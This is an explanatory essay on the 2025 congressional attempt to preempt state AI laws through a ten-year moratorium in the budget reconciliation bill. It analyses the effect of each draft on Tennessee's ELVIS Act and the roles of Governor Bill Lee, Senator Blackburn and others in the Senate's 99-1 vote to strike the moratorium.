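# Bill Lee, Tennessee and the 2025 fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

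## What would the 2025 moratorium have done?

On 22 May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending package. One section, the moratorium, would have barred every state for ten years from enforcing most of its laws on artificial intelligence. It never took effect, because the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it from the bill. Some of the stiffest resistance came from Tennessee Republicans, including Senator Marsha Blackburn, state attorney general Jonathan Skrmetti and Governor Bill Lee, who had signed a law against AI voice cloning in 2024.

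The moratorium's effect would have depended on which draft became law. The House version was a flat ban. The Senate version made compliance a condition of receiving federal broadband money, and the two parties never agreed on how much of that money was at risk.

### A ban on state law in a budget bill

Federal preemption means that federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Congress can preempt state laws expressly, by saying so in a statute. Courts can also infer preemption from a statute's structure and purpose, for instance when nobody could obey both the state and federal rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) lists drugs, banking, air transport and car safety among the industries that preemptive federal statutes shape. Those industries have federal rules of their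 own, but the moratorium would have expressly preempted state AI laws with no federal AI rules to replace them.

Putting the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill was odder still. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, but reconciliation limits debate on budget measures, so a simple majority can pass them. The Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, keeps non-budget matter out of these bills. A provision has to change federal spending or revenue, or the terms on which the government spends or collects money, and its effect on the budget must not be "merely incidental" to its effect on policy. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether provisions comply. If a senator objects to a provision and the chair agrees, it is removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it. The House has no such rule, so a ban on state laws could pass there.

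The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) describes a 2015 case that shows how fine the line can be between what the rule allows and what it forbids. The House had voted to repeal the legal requirement that most Americans hold health insurance. The parliamentarian advised that repeal broke the rule because the policy change far outweighed the savings, even though repealing it along with the matching requirement for employers would have saved roughly $147 billion over ten years. The Senate then kept the requirement but cut the penalty for ignoring it to zero, which was allowed. Ten years later, Senate Republicans tried something similar with AI by leaving the states' powers formally intact and acting through federal funding.

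### The House text

The version the House passed, reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), would have barred states and localities from enforcing any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce" for ten years from enactment. The section also gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with commercial AI, and this funding did not depend on what states did with their laws. Even a supporter of the ban, the Ohio Republican senator Bernie Moreno, was unsure that it could survive Senate procedure, Fortune (2025) reported.

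The section would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. It would not have repealed those laws or prevented legislatures from passing new ones. Because it covered "any law or regulation", regardless of when it was passed, it would have applied to existing statutes as well as future ones.

The moratorium's definitions covered much more than chatbots. It defined an automated decision system as any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making". Steve Elkins, a Democratic legislator who wrote Minnesota's privacy law, thought this would probably disable the law's provisions on profiling consumers, although they never mention AI. Collin Walke, a former Oklahoma legislator who had worked on privacy bills there,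 doubted that the moratorium would affect privacy laws. Both spoke to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, for *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state level powers*.

There were two exceptions. A state could go on enforcing a law that met all of these tests:

- Its main purpose and effect was to clear legal obstacles to AI, help people deploy it, or streamline things like permits, zoning and procurement so as to speed its adoption.
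- It put no substantive requirement on AI, such as a design standard, a documentation duty, civil liability or a tax. A requirement was acceptable if federal law imposed it, or if a generally applicable law imposed it in the same way on other systems doing comparable work.
- Any fee or bond it charged was reasonable, based on cost, and the same for AI as for comparable systems.

The other exception covered any provision that carries a criminal penalty. House Republicans added it shortly before the floor vote, along with the words about interstate commerce, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

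The first exception is narrower than it looks. The word "and" joins its tests, so on a literal reading a generally applicable law had to promote AI as well as treat it evenly. A civil ban on fraud, which no legislature passed to help AI along, would fail. (It would need the exception only if a court first found that it regulated AI.)

### From ban to funding condition

The Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, published its own version on 5 June. This version moved the moratorium into the law governing the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program, a fund of about $42.5 billion that Congress created in 2021 to extend internet service, much of it in rural areas. It also added $500 million to the fund and barred the government from committing BEAD money to any state that broke the moratorium.

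The committee described the moratorium as a condition that states could avoid by declining the money, but the text did not support that description. The Center for American Progress pointed out in *The Senate's AI Ban Applies to Every State, Not Just BEAD Recipients* that the clause containing the ban never mentioned funding and bound every "eligible entity", which means every state. The Center is a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, but it quoted the clause in full, and its reading is hard to dispute.

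Cruz's staff then rewrote the clause so that the ban applied only to states "to which amounts made available under this section are obligated" after the bill became law. Obligated money is legally committed but paid later. They also replaced the word "moratorium" with "temporary pause", Axios (2025) reported. Over the weekend of 21 June, the Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, cleared the provision, a decision that Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) called a surprise.

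Within days, MacDonough, the Senate parliamentarian, had reopened her review. Senators told Axios that she wanted a rewrite, and a source said this was because the text didn't make clear which pot of money the condition governed (*Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review*, 2025). Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who opposed the moratorium, called the reopening "unusual but wonderful". MacDonough approved the provision again on 27 June, after a new draft was produced that day. Cruz said "The issue is settled" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*.

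### $500 million or $42.5 billion?

How much of the fund the condition applied to was settled as a matter of Senate procedure, but Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, continued to argue that it applied to the whole fund.

Cruz said that only states that wanted a share of the new $500 million would have to agree to pause their AI laws. Cantwell disputed this in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, using Utah as an example under the draft that MacDonough had first cleared. Utah had $317 million in BEAD money committed to it but had not yet passed any on to the companies that would build the networks. It also had a law requiring businesses to disclose when a consumer is dealing with generative AI. The draft barred states out of compliance from using funds under "this section," which meant the entire BEAD statute. Utah would therefore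 have had to certify compliance even if it sought none of the new money, and the $317 million would have stayed frozen until it certified. The Commerce Department could also have canceled the award and reissued it with the condition attached.

Two lawyers outside the party fight, Bullock and Arnold (2025), thought she was partly right. In *The AI Moratorium*, they read the freeze as covering only new money, but they found that a different clause let the department take back "grant funds" from a state that broke the moratorium, with no limit on which funds or when the state had received them. A state that accepted any of the $500 million and later broke the moratorium, even by accident, could lose its whole BEAD award. Refusing the new money was safer, but if the department cancelled a state's award for some other reason, such as poor performance, the replacement money would come with the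 moratorium condition.

By 30 June, Cruz's office was saying that states could lose existing funds, but only if they took the extra money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). The remaining dispute was whether a state could protect its existing funds by refusing the extra money. The 27 June draft had strengthened Cruz's side of that dispute. In *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), the Center for American Progress conceded that the draft fixed nearly every problem it had raised about existing funds, though it still worried about one leftover phrase.

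Even on Cruz's reading, the bargain looks poor. Split evenly among the 56 states and territories in the programme, $500 million is about $9 million each. In return, Utah would have risked losing $317 million if it ever misjudged which of its laws "regulate" AI. The Commerce Department could have enforced the moratorium, and Bullock and Arnold thought private companies probably could too, by suing to block a state law or by raising the moratorium as a defence when a state sued them. In a second memo, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued that this private enforcement itself breached the Byrd rule, because a third party's right to sue is not part of the terms of a grant.

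Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department ran BEAD, weakened the case that the scheme was optional. On the day Cruz released the revised text, Lutnick wrote that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws", which it could do only if all 50 states signed up. His post does not show what the clause meant in law, but it is decent evidence of how he hoped to use it.

### The supporters' case

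State legislators filed more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and supporters of the moratorium argued that a company selling software nationally might have to comply with every one that passed. Cruz told CNBC that a 50-state patchwork would push AI development abroad and "cause America to lose the AI race to China". Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who co-chaired the House's task force on AI, called having many state laws "the fastest way to secure Chinese dominance of AI". Poynter (2025) reported both remarks and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's complaint about the difficulty of complying with 50 sets of rules. Moreno added that AI crosses state borders and that the Constitution gives the federal government power over interstate commerce.

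Some supporters of the moratorium worried about particular states. The Club for Growth, a conservative group, said that "states like California & Colorado shouldn't regulate AI to death". Colorado had passed the first broad state law on high-risk automated decisions. California's privacy agency was proposing to make businesses let people opt out of automated decision-making. Two analysts at the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, noted in Reason (2025) that the agency itself estimated first-year compliance costs at $3.5 billion. This was probably the supporters' best figure, since it came from the regulator. The American Innovators Network, which lobbies for startups, said that young companies could not follow dozens of rulebooks on "a paper-thin budget".

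The moratorium had broad backing. Its supporters in Congress included Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chaired the House committee where the provision began. Lutnick was its public champion in the administration, and the National Association of Manufacturers thanked the Trump administration for its leadership on the issue. The US Chamber of Commerce, the National Retail Federation, the Consumer Technology Association and the tech lobby NetChoice all supported a pause. Conservative groups were split. Americans for Prosperity was in favour, while *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025), a release from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee, lists the Heritage Foundation among the opponents. The release also lists the AI company Anthropic as an opponent.

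The patchwork of state AI laws was real, but it was smaller than the headline number of bills because most bills fail. Poynter counted about 75 measures adopted that year by 28 states and the Virgin Islands. Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, feared that state-by-state rules for the most advanced models would be "really damaging", but he also told the IAPP's audience that the patchwork of state privacy laws had become "manageable".

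The moratorium's ten-year length was the harder problem. Supporters said it would give Congress time to write a national standard, but nothing in the text required Congress to write one. Giovanni Capriglione, the Texas Republican behind his state's AI law, did not expect it to. He said Congress had long struggled to pass anything on "super complicated, technical things like this".

### What Tennessee had to lose

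Tennessee's best-known AI law is the Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, which Lee signed on 21 March 2024 and which took effect that July. It added voice to the name, image and likeness already protected by the state's right of publicity, a person's legal right to control the commercial use of their identity. Lee's office presented the act as protecting songwriters and performers from the misuse of AI, and said music supports more than 61,000 jobs in the state (Tennessee Governor's Office, *Gov. Lee Signs ELVIS Act Into Law*, 2024). The law goes further than that. Rothman, a specialist in this field, found the addition of voice uncontroversial but warned that the act also greatly widened liability and cut back the exemptions (*Tennessee Governor Signs ELVIS Act, Greatly Expanding State's Publicity Statute*, 2024).

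Nashville's NewsChannel 5 reported in *Provision in federal budget bill would block states from regulating artificial intelligence* that the moratorium would make existing Tennessee statutes, such as the ELVIS Act, "null and void". Skrmetti raised a wider concern in a statement from the Tennessee Attorney General's Office (2025), saying that without state oversight Americans would suffer repeated violations of privacy, consumer protection and antitrust law. Cruz's committee replied that its final text "explicitly preserves" the states' authority over the right of publicity and does not affect their technology-neutral laws.

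## Would it have voided the ELVIS Act?

No version of the moratorium would have repealed the ELVIS Act, but several could have made part of it unenforceable for years. The part aimed at companies that supply voice-cloning tools was most at risk, while the right to sue someone who publishes a fake of your voice was safer.

### What the Act does

The Act amended a 1984 statute that exists because of Elvis Presley's estate. Fowler and Fowler recount in *Why Tennessee's ELVIS Act Is the King of Artificial Intelligence Protections* that a federal appeals court ruled in 1980 that a celebrity's right of publicity died with the celebrity, and that Tennessee's legislature responded by creating a right that heirs could inherit. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024) added voice to that right and defines it as a sound "readily identifiable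 and attributable to a particular individual", whether the voice is real or simulated.

A person can now face a lawsuit for any of these:

- Using someone's name, photograph, voice or likeness without consent to advertise, sell or raise funds. This is the core of the 1984 law, with voice added.
- Making someone's voice or likeness available to the public while knowing that they did not authorise it. The publisher does not have to be advertising anything.
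- Distributing software, or any other tool, device or service, whose main purpose or function is to generate the voice, likeness or photograph of a particular person who can be identified, again while knowing that the person did not authorise it.

Under the ELVIS Act, a court can order the defendant to stop, seize the equipment involved, and award the victim's losses plus the defendant's profits. A record label with an exclusive contract can sue on its artist's behalf. News, comment and parody are exempt to the extent that the First Amendment protects them.

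Anyone who commits an "unauthorized use" is also guilty of a Class A misdemeanor, which the law firm Alston & Bird says carries up to eleven months and 29 days in jail. Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024), which marks the changes against the old text, shows that this clause was already in the law. Legislators kept its wording in 2024 but widened the list of conduct it refers to.

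The Act never uses the words "artificial intelligence", but Lee's office promoted it as an AI law and it was widely understood as one. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) wrote that the tool provision "takes direct aim at AI platforms". This mismatch between wording and purpose caused most of the uncertainty in 2025 about whether the moratorium would void the Act, because the moratorium would have blocked laws that regulated AI but spared some generally applicable laws.

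### A singer with a cloned voice

Suppose someone uses an app built to imitate a particular Nashville singer, makes a new song in her voice and posts it online. The singer sues the uploader for publishing her voice and the app's maker for distributing the tool.

Her claim against the uploader has little to do with AI. She has to prove that the voice is identifiably hers, that he made it available to the public, and that he knew she had not agreed. Latham & Watkins' *The ELVIS Act* points out that the voice right may also cover human soundalikes, so she might have the same claim if he had hired an impressionist. A law that treats human and AI imitations alike is about as generally applicable as a law on fake voices can be.

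The claim against the app's maker looks much more like a rule about AI. Its wording is neutral and would in principle cover a mechanical device that did the same job, but it is hard to think of many tools other than AI that produce convincing new songs in a particular person's voice. If the singer won an order to take the app off the market, the court would be directly restricting an AI system.

(She might lose this second claim under Tennessee law anyway. The maker of a general app, which clones whatever voice a user feeds it, could argue that its primary purpose is not to produce any "particular" person's voice.)

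### Under the House text

The singer could argue that her claim against the uploader fell outside a ban on laws that regulate AI, because the Act regulates the publishing of voices, however they are made. That argument is good, but it is much weaker for her claim against the app's maker, whom she would be suing for supplying software.

The exception for generally applicable laws would probably not have preserved the app claim. The text of the tool provision treats AI like any comparable technology, but the exception, read literally, covered only laws that promote AI, and the ELVIS Act does not promote AI.

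The exception for criminal penalties was more promising. In AGORA's copy of the bill, this exception saved any provision "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty". Publishing someone's voice without authorisation is a misdemeanor in Tennessee, so a prosecutor could still have charged the uploader.

It is less clear whether the singer could still have sued, because the wording allows two readings. On the broader reading, every way of enforcing the provision survives because it carries a criminal penalty, and that includes her suit for damages. On the narrower reading, "to the extent that" saves only the prosecution.

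The app's maker could also have argued that the crime is "unauthorized use", and that supplying a tool is not obviously a use of anybody's voice. But Fowler and Fowler list supplying a tool as one of three types of unauthorised use, and Alston & Bird treat any violation of the Act as a crime, so the exception probably covered it, though a defence lawyer would certainly have contested this.

It is also unclear whether the ban would have stopped private suits, such as one brought by a singer. It said that no "State or political subdivision" could enforce the affected laws, so a court might have let private suits go ahead. But the drafters listed "civil liability" among the burdens that state law could not place on AI, which suggests that they meant to stop those suits too.

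### Cruz against Skrmetti

The Senate Commerce Committee's draft of 5 June removed the exception for criminal penalties, as shown by the full text in TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025). This weakened the ELVIS Act's position, since a prosecutor could no longer rely on that exception. The draft also dropped the comparison with non-AI systems, referring instead to "a generally applicable law, such as a body of common law", but it kept the "and" that caused problems in the House text. By the end of June, Bullock and Arnold were describing generally applicable laws as exempt without that limitation.

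On 26 June, Cruz said the text "does not impact in any way the Elvis Act", according to Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law*. The Act is a right of publicity law, not a copyright law, but senators used the terms loosely that week. Cruz's spokeswoman, Macarena Martinez, said the provision contained "no prohibition against a state's generally applicable law" on matters such as privacy and child safety.

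Skrmetti disagreed the same day, writing on X that the moratorium's "broad definitions and broad preemption continue to create too much risk" for the ELVIS Act and for the Tennessee Information Protection Act, the state's privacy law. Adams (2025) reported both his post and Martinez's defence in *Budget Bill's Ban on Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Draws States' Ire*.

Cruz predicted with certainty how the courts would rule. Skrmetti said only that Tennessee could not count on that ruling, which is much easier to defend. Cruz was probably right about the uploader, but his "in any way" was too strong, because a court could easily have decided that the tool provision was a rule about AI.

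Skrmetti's doubts about the definitions have held up well. Six months later, Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, found "very little agreement among experts" on what "generally applicable" means in this setting, so a state attorney general had reason to worry about a statute's survival depending on the term. Some votes also depended on what it meant. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming told Privacy Daily that she would probably stay with Cruz if he was correct about laws like the ELVIS Act.

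### Five years, a list and a proviso

On 29 June Blackburn announced a compromise with Cruz that cut the moratorium from ten years to five and kept the link to broadband money. She said it would exempt state laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", according to Axios (2025).

The clause meant to do this, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, exempted generally applicable laws, such as common law and laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity, and the protection of a person's "name, image, voice, or likeness". To qualify, a law had to be one that "may address without undue or disproportionate burden" AI systems to carry out its broader purpose.

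Critics thought the proviso undid the listed exemptions. Bullock and Arnold published an objection that same evening, writing that the ELVIS Act would very likely fail the test because its burden falls almost entirely on AI companies. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, argued that laws against AI-driven harms burden AI disproportionately "by necessity". Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the carve-outs "meaningless" in a set of reactions that the Senate Commerce Committee published.

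In the singer's case, the app's maker would point out that hardly anyone outside the AI business makes voice-cloning tools, so a rule against distributing them burdens AI more than anything else. She could answer that the burden is fair, given what the app does. But the clause said "undue *or* disproportionate", so her claim might still fail if the burden, though fair, fell mostly on AI.

All of this assumes that the proviso applied to the whole list and not just to its last item, common law. Bullock and Arnold thought it did, partly because a comma separated the proviso from the list. The clause as Cantwell's office printed it has no comma there, so this argument depends on which copy was exact. They also argued, without relying on the comma, that common law is general by nature and unlikely to single out AI, so a proviso that limited only common law would have had almost no effect.

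*The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, defended the compromise. It argued that generally applicable laws were already exempt and that the new list "simply adds a few specific mentions". That argument helps the claim against the uploader, but it does little for the claim against the app's maker, where the whole dispute is over whether the tool provision is generally applicable.

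The critics overstated their case in places. Bullock and Arnold wrote that laws like the ELVIS Act "almost exclusively target AI systems and outputs", which is a fair description of the tool provision but wrong about the rest of the act, including an advertising rule that is forty years old. A judge would also have hesitated to hold that a clause naming the protection of a person's voice did not protect the country's best-known voice law, which was a main reason for the clause.

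Still, winning would have taken time and money. Cantwell said that states, parents and consumers would have to prove that a law's burden was not undue or disproportionate. The clause she quoted did not specify who had to prove this, but courts often require it of whoever relies on an exemption. The singer might then have had to argue about burdens on the AI industry before she could argue about her own voice. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, expected the wording to lead to a lot of litigation and a new kind of patchwork.

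It is unclear whether the compromise protected criminal enforcement. Cantwell's list of threatened laws is inconsistent on this. It includes criminal laws against non-consensual intimate images, but only those election deepfake laws that "do not impose criminal penalties".

### Void, dormant or expensive

NewsChannel 5's phrase "null and void" was wrong for every version of the ban. A legislature has to pass a voided law again to restore it. The House text only suspended enforcement, so the blocked parts of the ELVIS Act would have come back into force in 2035 unless Congress extended the ban. This legal difference would have been little help to a singer whose voice someone cloned in 2026.

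If the late June Senate drafts put only the new $500 million at stake, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported, Tennessee could have refused its share and kept enforcing the whole Act. Cantwell, who opposed the compromise, argued that Lutnick could withhold approval of a state's broadband plan until the state accepted the new money and the pause that came with it.

| Version | Suit against the uploader | Suit against the app's maker | Tennessee's way out |
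|---|---|---|---|
| House text | Probably survives | Probably blocked for ten years, unless the criminal-penalty exception saves it | None |
| Senate draft, 5 June | Probably survives | Probably blocked for ten years | None, if the ban bound every state as worded |
| Senate drafts, late June | Probably survives | In serious doubt for ten years | Refuse the new money |
| Cruz-Blackburn compromise | Probably survives, after a fight over the proviso | In serious doubt for five years | Refuse the new money |

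The warning about the ELVIS Act was strongest against the 5 June draft, which had no exception for criminal penalties and, read literally, no way for Tennessee to opt out. It was nearly as strong against the House text, at least for the tool provision. Against the late June drafts, it was a reasonable warning about legal risk. The compromise named the right that Blackburn wanted to protect, but its proviso gave the app's maker a new argument against it. The compromise's one clear gain for the ELVIS Act was that the uncertainty would have ended five years sooner.

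## How did Lee, the Republican governors and Blackburn help defeat it?

Lee's documented part in the defeat was signing a letter. Blackburn did far more. She initially opposed the moratorium, then agreed to keep a shorter version, backed out of that agreement within a day and offered the amendment that removed the moratorium.

### The letter Lee signed

Seventeen Republican governors (2025) wrote on 27 June to the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, asking them to strip the moratorium from the budget bill. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led the effort. Lee signed, as did the governors of South Dakota and Louisiana, the home states of Thune and Johnson.

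The governors began by praising the bill for its tax cuts, welfare changes and border security, and called the moratorium "one small portion" of it. That let them oppose the moratorium without opposing President Trump.

The governors then cited what states had already done. Arkansas had written basic copyright rules for generative AI and passed laws against using people's likenesses without consent and making sexually explicit AI images of them. Utah required businesses to disclose when a person was dealing with AI. The governors complained that such protections would have to wait ten years for "as-yet-unwritten regulations" from Congress. This was their best point, since the moratorium did not require Congress to write any.

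They also accused Congress of "burying" the provision without a proper public debate, and there was good evidence for that. MeriTalk reported that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill in May and later said she hadn't noticed the moratorium in it.

The governors' answer to the China argument was weaker. Cruz argued that 50 sets of rules would slow American AI companies down. The governors agreed that AI was a new front in competition with China, and pointed out that states had banned Chinese-linked companies from owning farmland and property near military bases, but those bans have nothing to do with the burden of state AI rules. On that, they only asserted that state laws curbed AI's worst excesses while encouraging its growth.

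The governors also made the moratorium sound harsher than the Senate version was by then. They wrote that it would take away every state's right to regulate AI "in any way" and never mentioned broadband money. Earlier the same day, according to Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill*, the parliamentarian had cleared the Senate version on the basis that it applied only to the new $500 million, which a state could refuse. The letter described the House text more fairly. That text bound every state, and negotiators could still have revived it.

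The governors did not mention the ELVIS Act, Tennessee's main reason to worry, in the one document that ties Lee to the fight. This may simply be because they were listing laws from "just the past year", and Lee had signed the act 15 months earlier.

Lee may have lobbied in private, but he does not seem to have made any public statement of his own about the moratorium. Sanders wrote an op-ed for the Washington Post, posted on X and issued a press release after the vote. The Nashville Scene illustrated its story on Tennessee's opposition with a photograph of Lee signing the ELVIS Act, but the Tennesseans it quoted were Blackburn and Skrmetti. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (2025), Blackburn praised the ELVIS Act and credited Sanders by name for Arkansas's laws, but did not mention Lee.

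### The governors who did not sign

The country had 27 Republican governors at the time, so ten did not sign: those of Florida, Indiana, Mississippi, Nevada, New Hampshire, Ohio, Texas, Vermont, Virginia and West Virginia. That doesn't mean they supported the moratorium. Florida's Ron DeSantis proposed an "AI Bill of Rights" with new consumer protections that December, according to Stateline's *States will keep pushing AI laws despite Trump's efforts to stop them* (2025). In all of the ten states except Florida, Texas and West Virginia, the attorney general had already signed a letter against the moratorium in May.

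Democrats also disagreed about the moratorium. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, had signed the law on high-risk automated decisions that worried many of the moratorium's supporters. But his spokesperson told Bloomberg in May that Polis supported the House proposal, Stateline reported. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, was helping to lead the opposition.

### Tennessee's other officials

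Skrmetti joined the fight six weeks before Lee did. On 16 May he and the attorneys general of Colorado, New Hampshire and Vermont sent Congress a letter that 36 others signed, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (2025). Blackburn later put the number of state attorneys general at 37 rather than 40, which leaves out the District of Columbia, American Samoa and the US Virgin Islands. The attorneys general warned that a ban would disrupt hundreds of laws and bills from both parties, including some laws that had been in force for many years.

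Skrmetti made a more practical version of the argument at a press conference on 18 June, transcribed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025). He admitted that older laws already covered some misuse of AI, such as meat producers and landlords using it to fix prices. In those cases, he said, Tennessee "would have an argument under the exception" for such laws, but the companies could argue in response that the moratorium blocked any consumer protection case over a product that contained AI. He also doubted that older laws could keep up as AI products became more sophisticated.

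Bo Watson, a Republican state senator, spoke against the moratorium on 26 June at an online event with seven other Republican state legislators. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI's risks, hosted the event. Watson said states should defend their right to regulate the industry because AI "has particular impact at the local level", according to Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*. Brandon Guffey of South Carolina said that if the moratorium passed, he would pass AI regulations just to challenge it in court.

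Tennessee's Republicans in the US House, by contrast, had all voted for the bill that contained the moratorium. Steve Cohen, the state's only Democrat in Congress, voted against it. The bill passed by a single vote, so any one of those Republicans could have defeated it by switching sides.

Their votes don't necessarily show support for the moratorium, because the bill contained most of Trump's domestic agenda and Greene was probably not the only member who had missed the section on AI. Blackburn and Tennessee's other senator, Bill Hagerty, also supported the bill, and Lee praised it in the governors' letter. Lee and Blackburn wanted the bill without the moratorium, but neither seems to have threatened to oppose the bill over it.

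### Blackburn makes a deal and leaves it

At the 18 June press conference she hosted with Cantwell, Blackburn said the moratorium would stop Tennessee from carrying out the ELVIS Act. She compared the act to the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill she backed that would create a national right against unauthorised digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness. She said she wanted a national standard, but that the states were "standing in the gap" until there was one. The Nashville Scene reported that she left before reporters could ask questions.

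Blackburn therefore objected only to preempting state law without putting anything in its place, which helps explain why she was willing to bargain with Cruz.

By 26 June Blackburn's doubts were affecting other Republicans. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina told Privacy Daily that he understood the need for uniform rules, but that Blackburn had suggested the text might "deny copyright protections". He was trying to find out whether she and Cruz could resolve the issue. Steve Daines of Montana thought both sides had a good argument, and Chuck Grassley of Iowa was leaning towards supporting the moratorium.

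Blackburn and Cruz reached their five-year compromise on the evening of Sunday 29 June. Lutnick called it a "pragmatic compromise" on Monday, CFO Dive reported. Cruz later told the Senate that Trump had thought it was "a terrific agreement".

Opponents organised in less than a day. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, complained that the senators had developed the wording without its input. Americans for Responsible Innovation and a coalition of more than 130 organisations attacked the proviso about burdens on AI. Unions representing dockworkers and screenwriters also objected. Cantwell's office published these statements on Monday in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The same day, she and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, filed an amendment to remove the moratorium.

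Late on Monday Blackburn gave up on the deal. She thanked Cruz for his efforts but said the wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", according to Hendrix (2025), in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*. She argued that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed preemptive laws of its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a bill she backed that would put duties on online platforms used by minors. She and Cantwell then introduced their own amendment to strike the section. According to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025), the amendment also removed the extra $500 million for broadband and AI infrastructure.

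### The vote before dawn

The Senate was by then holding a "vote-a-rama", the long series of votes at the end of a reconciliation debate when senators can offer as many amendments as they like. It ran through the night, so the Congressional Record (2025) lists the AI vote under 30 June even though it took place on 1 July. Thune had scheduled two AI amendments, the Blackburn-Cruz compromise and Blackburn's amendment to strike the whole section.

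Cruz rose to speak at 4:04 a.m., according to the U.S. Senate (2025) press gallery's log. He said the deal "would have passed easily" if "the other side" had not backed out. He blamed outside interests, including China, California governor Gavin Newsom and the leader of a teachers' union. Brown and O'Brien (2025) pointed out in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that he left out the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had opposed the moratorium.

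Cruz then withdrew the compromise. He proposed that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, because many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". A voice vote leaves no record of how each senator voted.

Blackburn told the Senate that Congress had repeatedly failed to pass laws on online privacy and AI, while the states had passed their own and were protecting children and entertainers. She then asked for a recorded vote, and the result was 99 to 1.

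### How much opposition was there really?

Senators' opposition to the moratorium was much weaker than the 99 to 1 vote to strike it suggests. Cruz voted to strike his own provision. So did Moreno, who had supported the House ban, and Grassley, who had been leaning towards the moratorium. Lummis also voted to strike it, five days after telling Privacy Daily that she was "more interested in the moratorium" than in states' rights on this issue. They probably had not all come to dislike the policy in less than a week.

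Once Cruz had withdrawn the compromise, senators could either remove the section or keep the ten-year version, and its author had just recommended removing it. Supporters of the moratorium who voted to keep it would have gained nothing and been recorded on the losing side. The well-known tally exists because Blackburn did not accept a voice vote.

Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against the amendment. He had announced that weekend that he would not run again, which he said left him free "to call balls and strikes as I see fit", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Senate Scraps Controversial AI Moratorium In Overnight Voting Session*. Later that day he voted against the entire bill. He had less reason than most Republicans to vote with the other senators, but it is unclear whether he favoured the moratorium.

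A better measure is how many Republicans would have voted to strike if Cruz had fought for his original text. With all 47 Democrats and independents in favour, the amendment needed four Republicans, as Axios (2025) calculated on the eve of the vote. There were five likely candidates:

- Blackburn herself.
- Josh Hawley of Missouri, who had promised to try to strip the provision.
- Rand Paul of Kentucky, who opposed it on states' rights grounds.
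- Susan Collins of Maine and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, who cosponsored Blackburn's amendment.

That gives an estimate of 52 to 48. It is rough, because Collins and Murkowski signed on to the amendment only after the deal had collapsed, and other Republicans might have joined them. But it probably reflects the strength of the opposition that weekend better than the 99 to 1 vote does.

### Blackburn, the governors or the arithmetic?

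Blackburn's reversal was the immediate cause of the defeat. On Monday morning she and Cruz had a deal that the commerce secretary supported, but by that night she had withdrawn from it. Cruz's claim that it would have passed easily is self-serving, but Jim Steyer, head of Common Sense Media, who opposed the moratorium, thought that hours earlier "it looked like the moratorium might have survived".

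Blackburn's reversal mattered so much partly because she had made the deal herself. If she had held to her position of 18 June, Cruz would have taken his ten-year text to the vote with perhaps five Republicans opposed. He might well have lost anyway, but by a much narrower margin.

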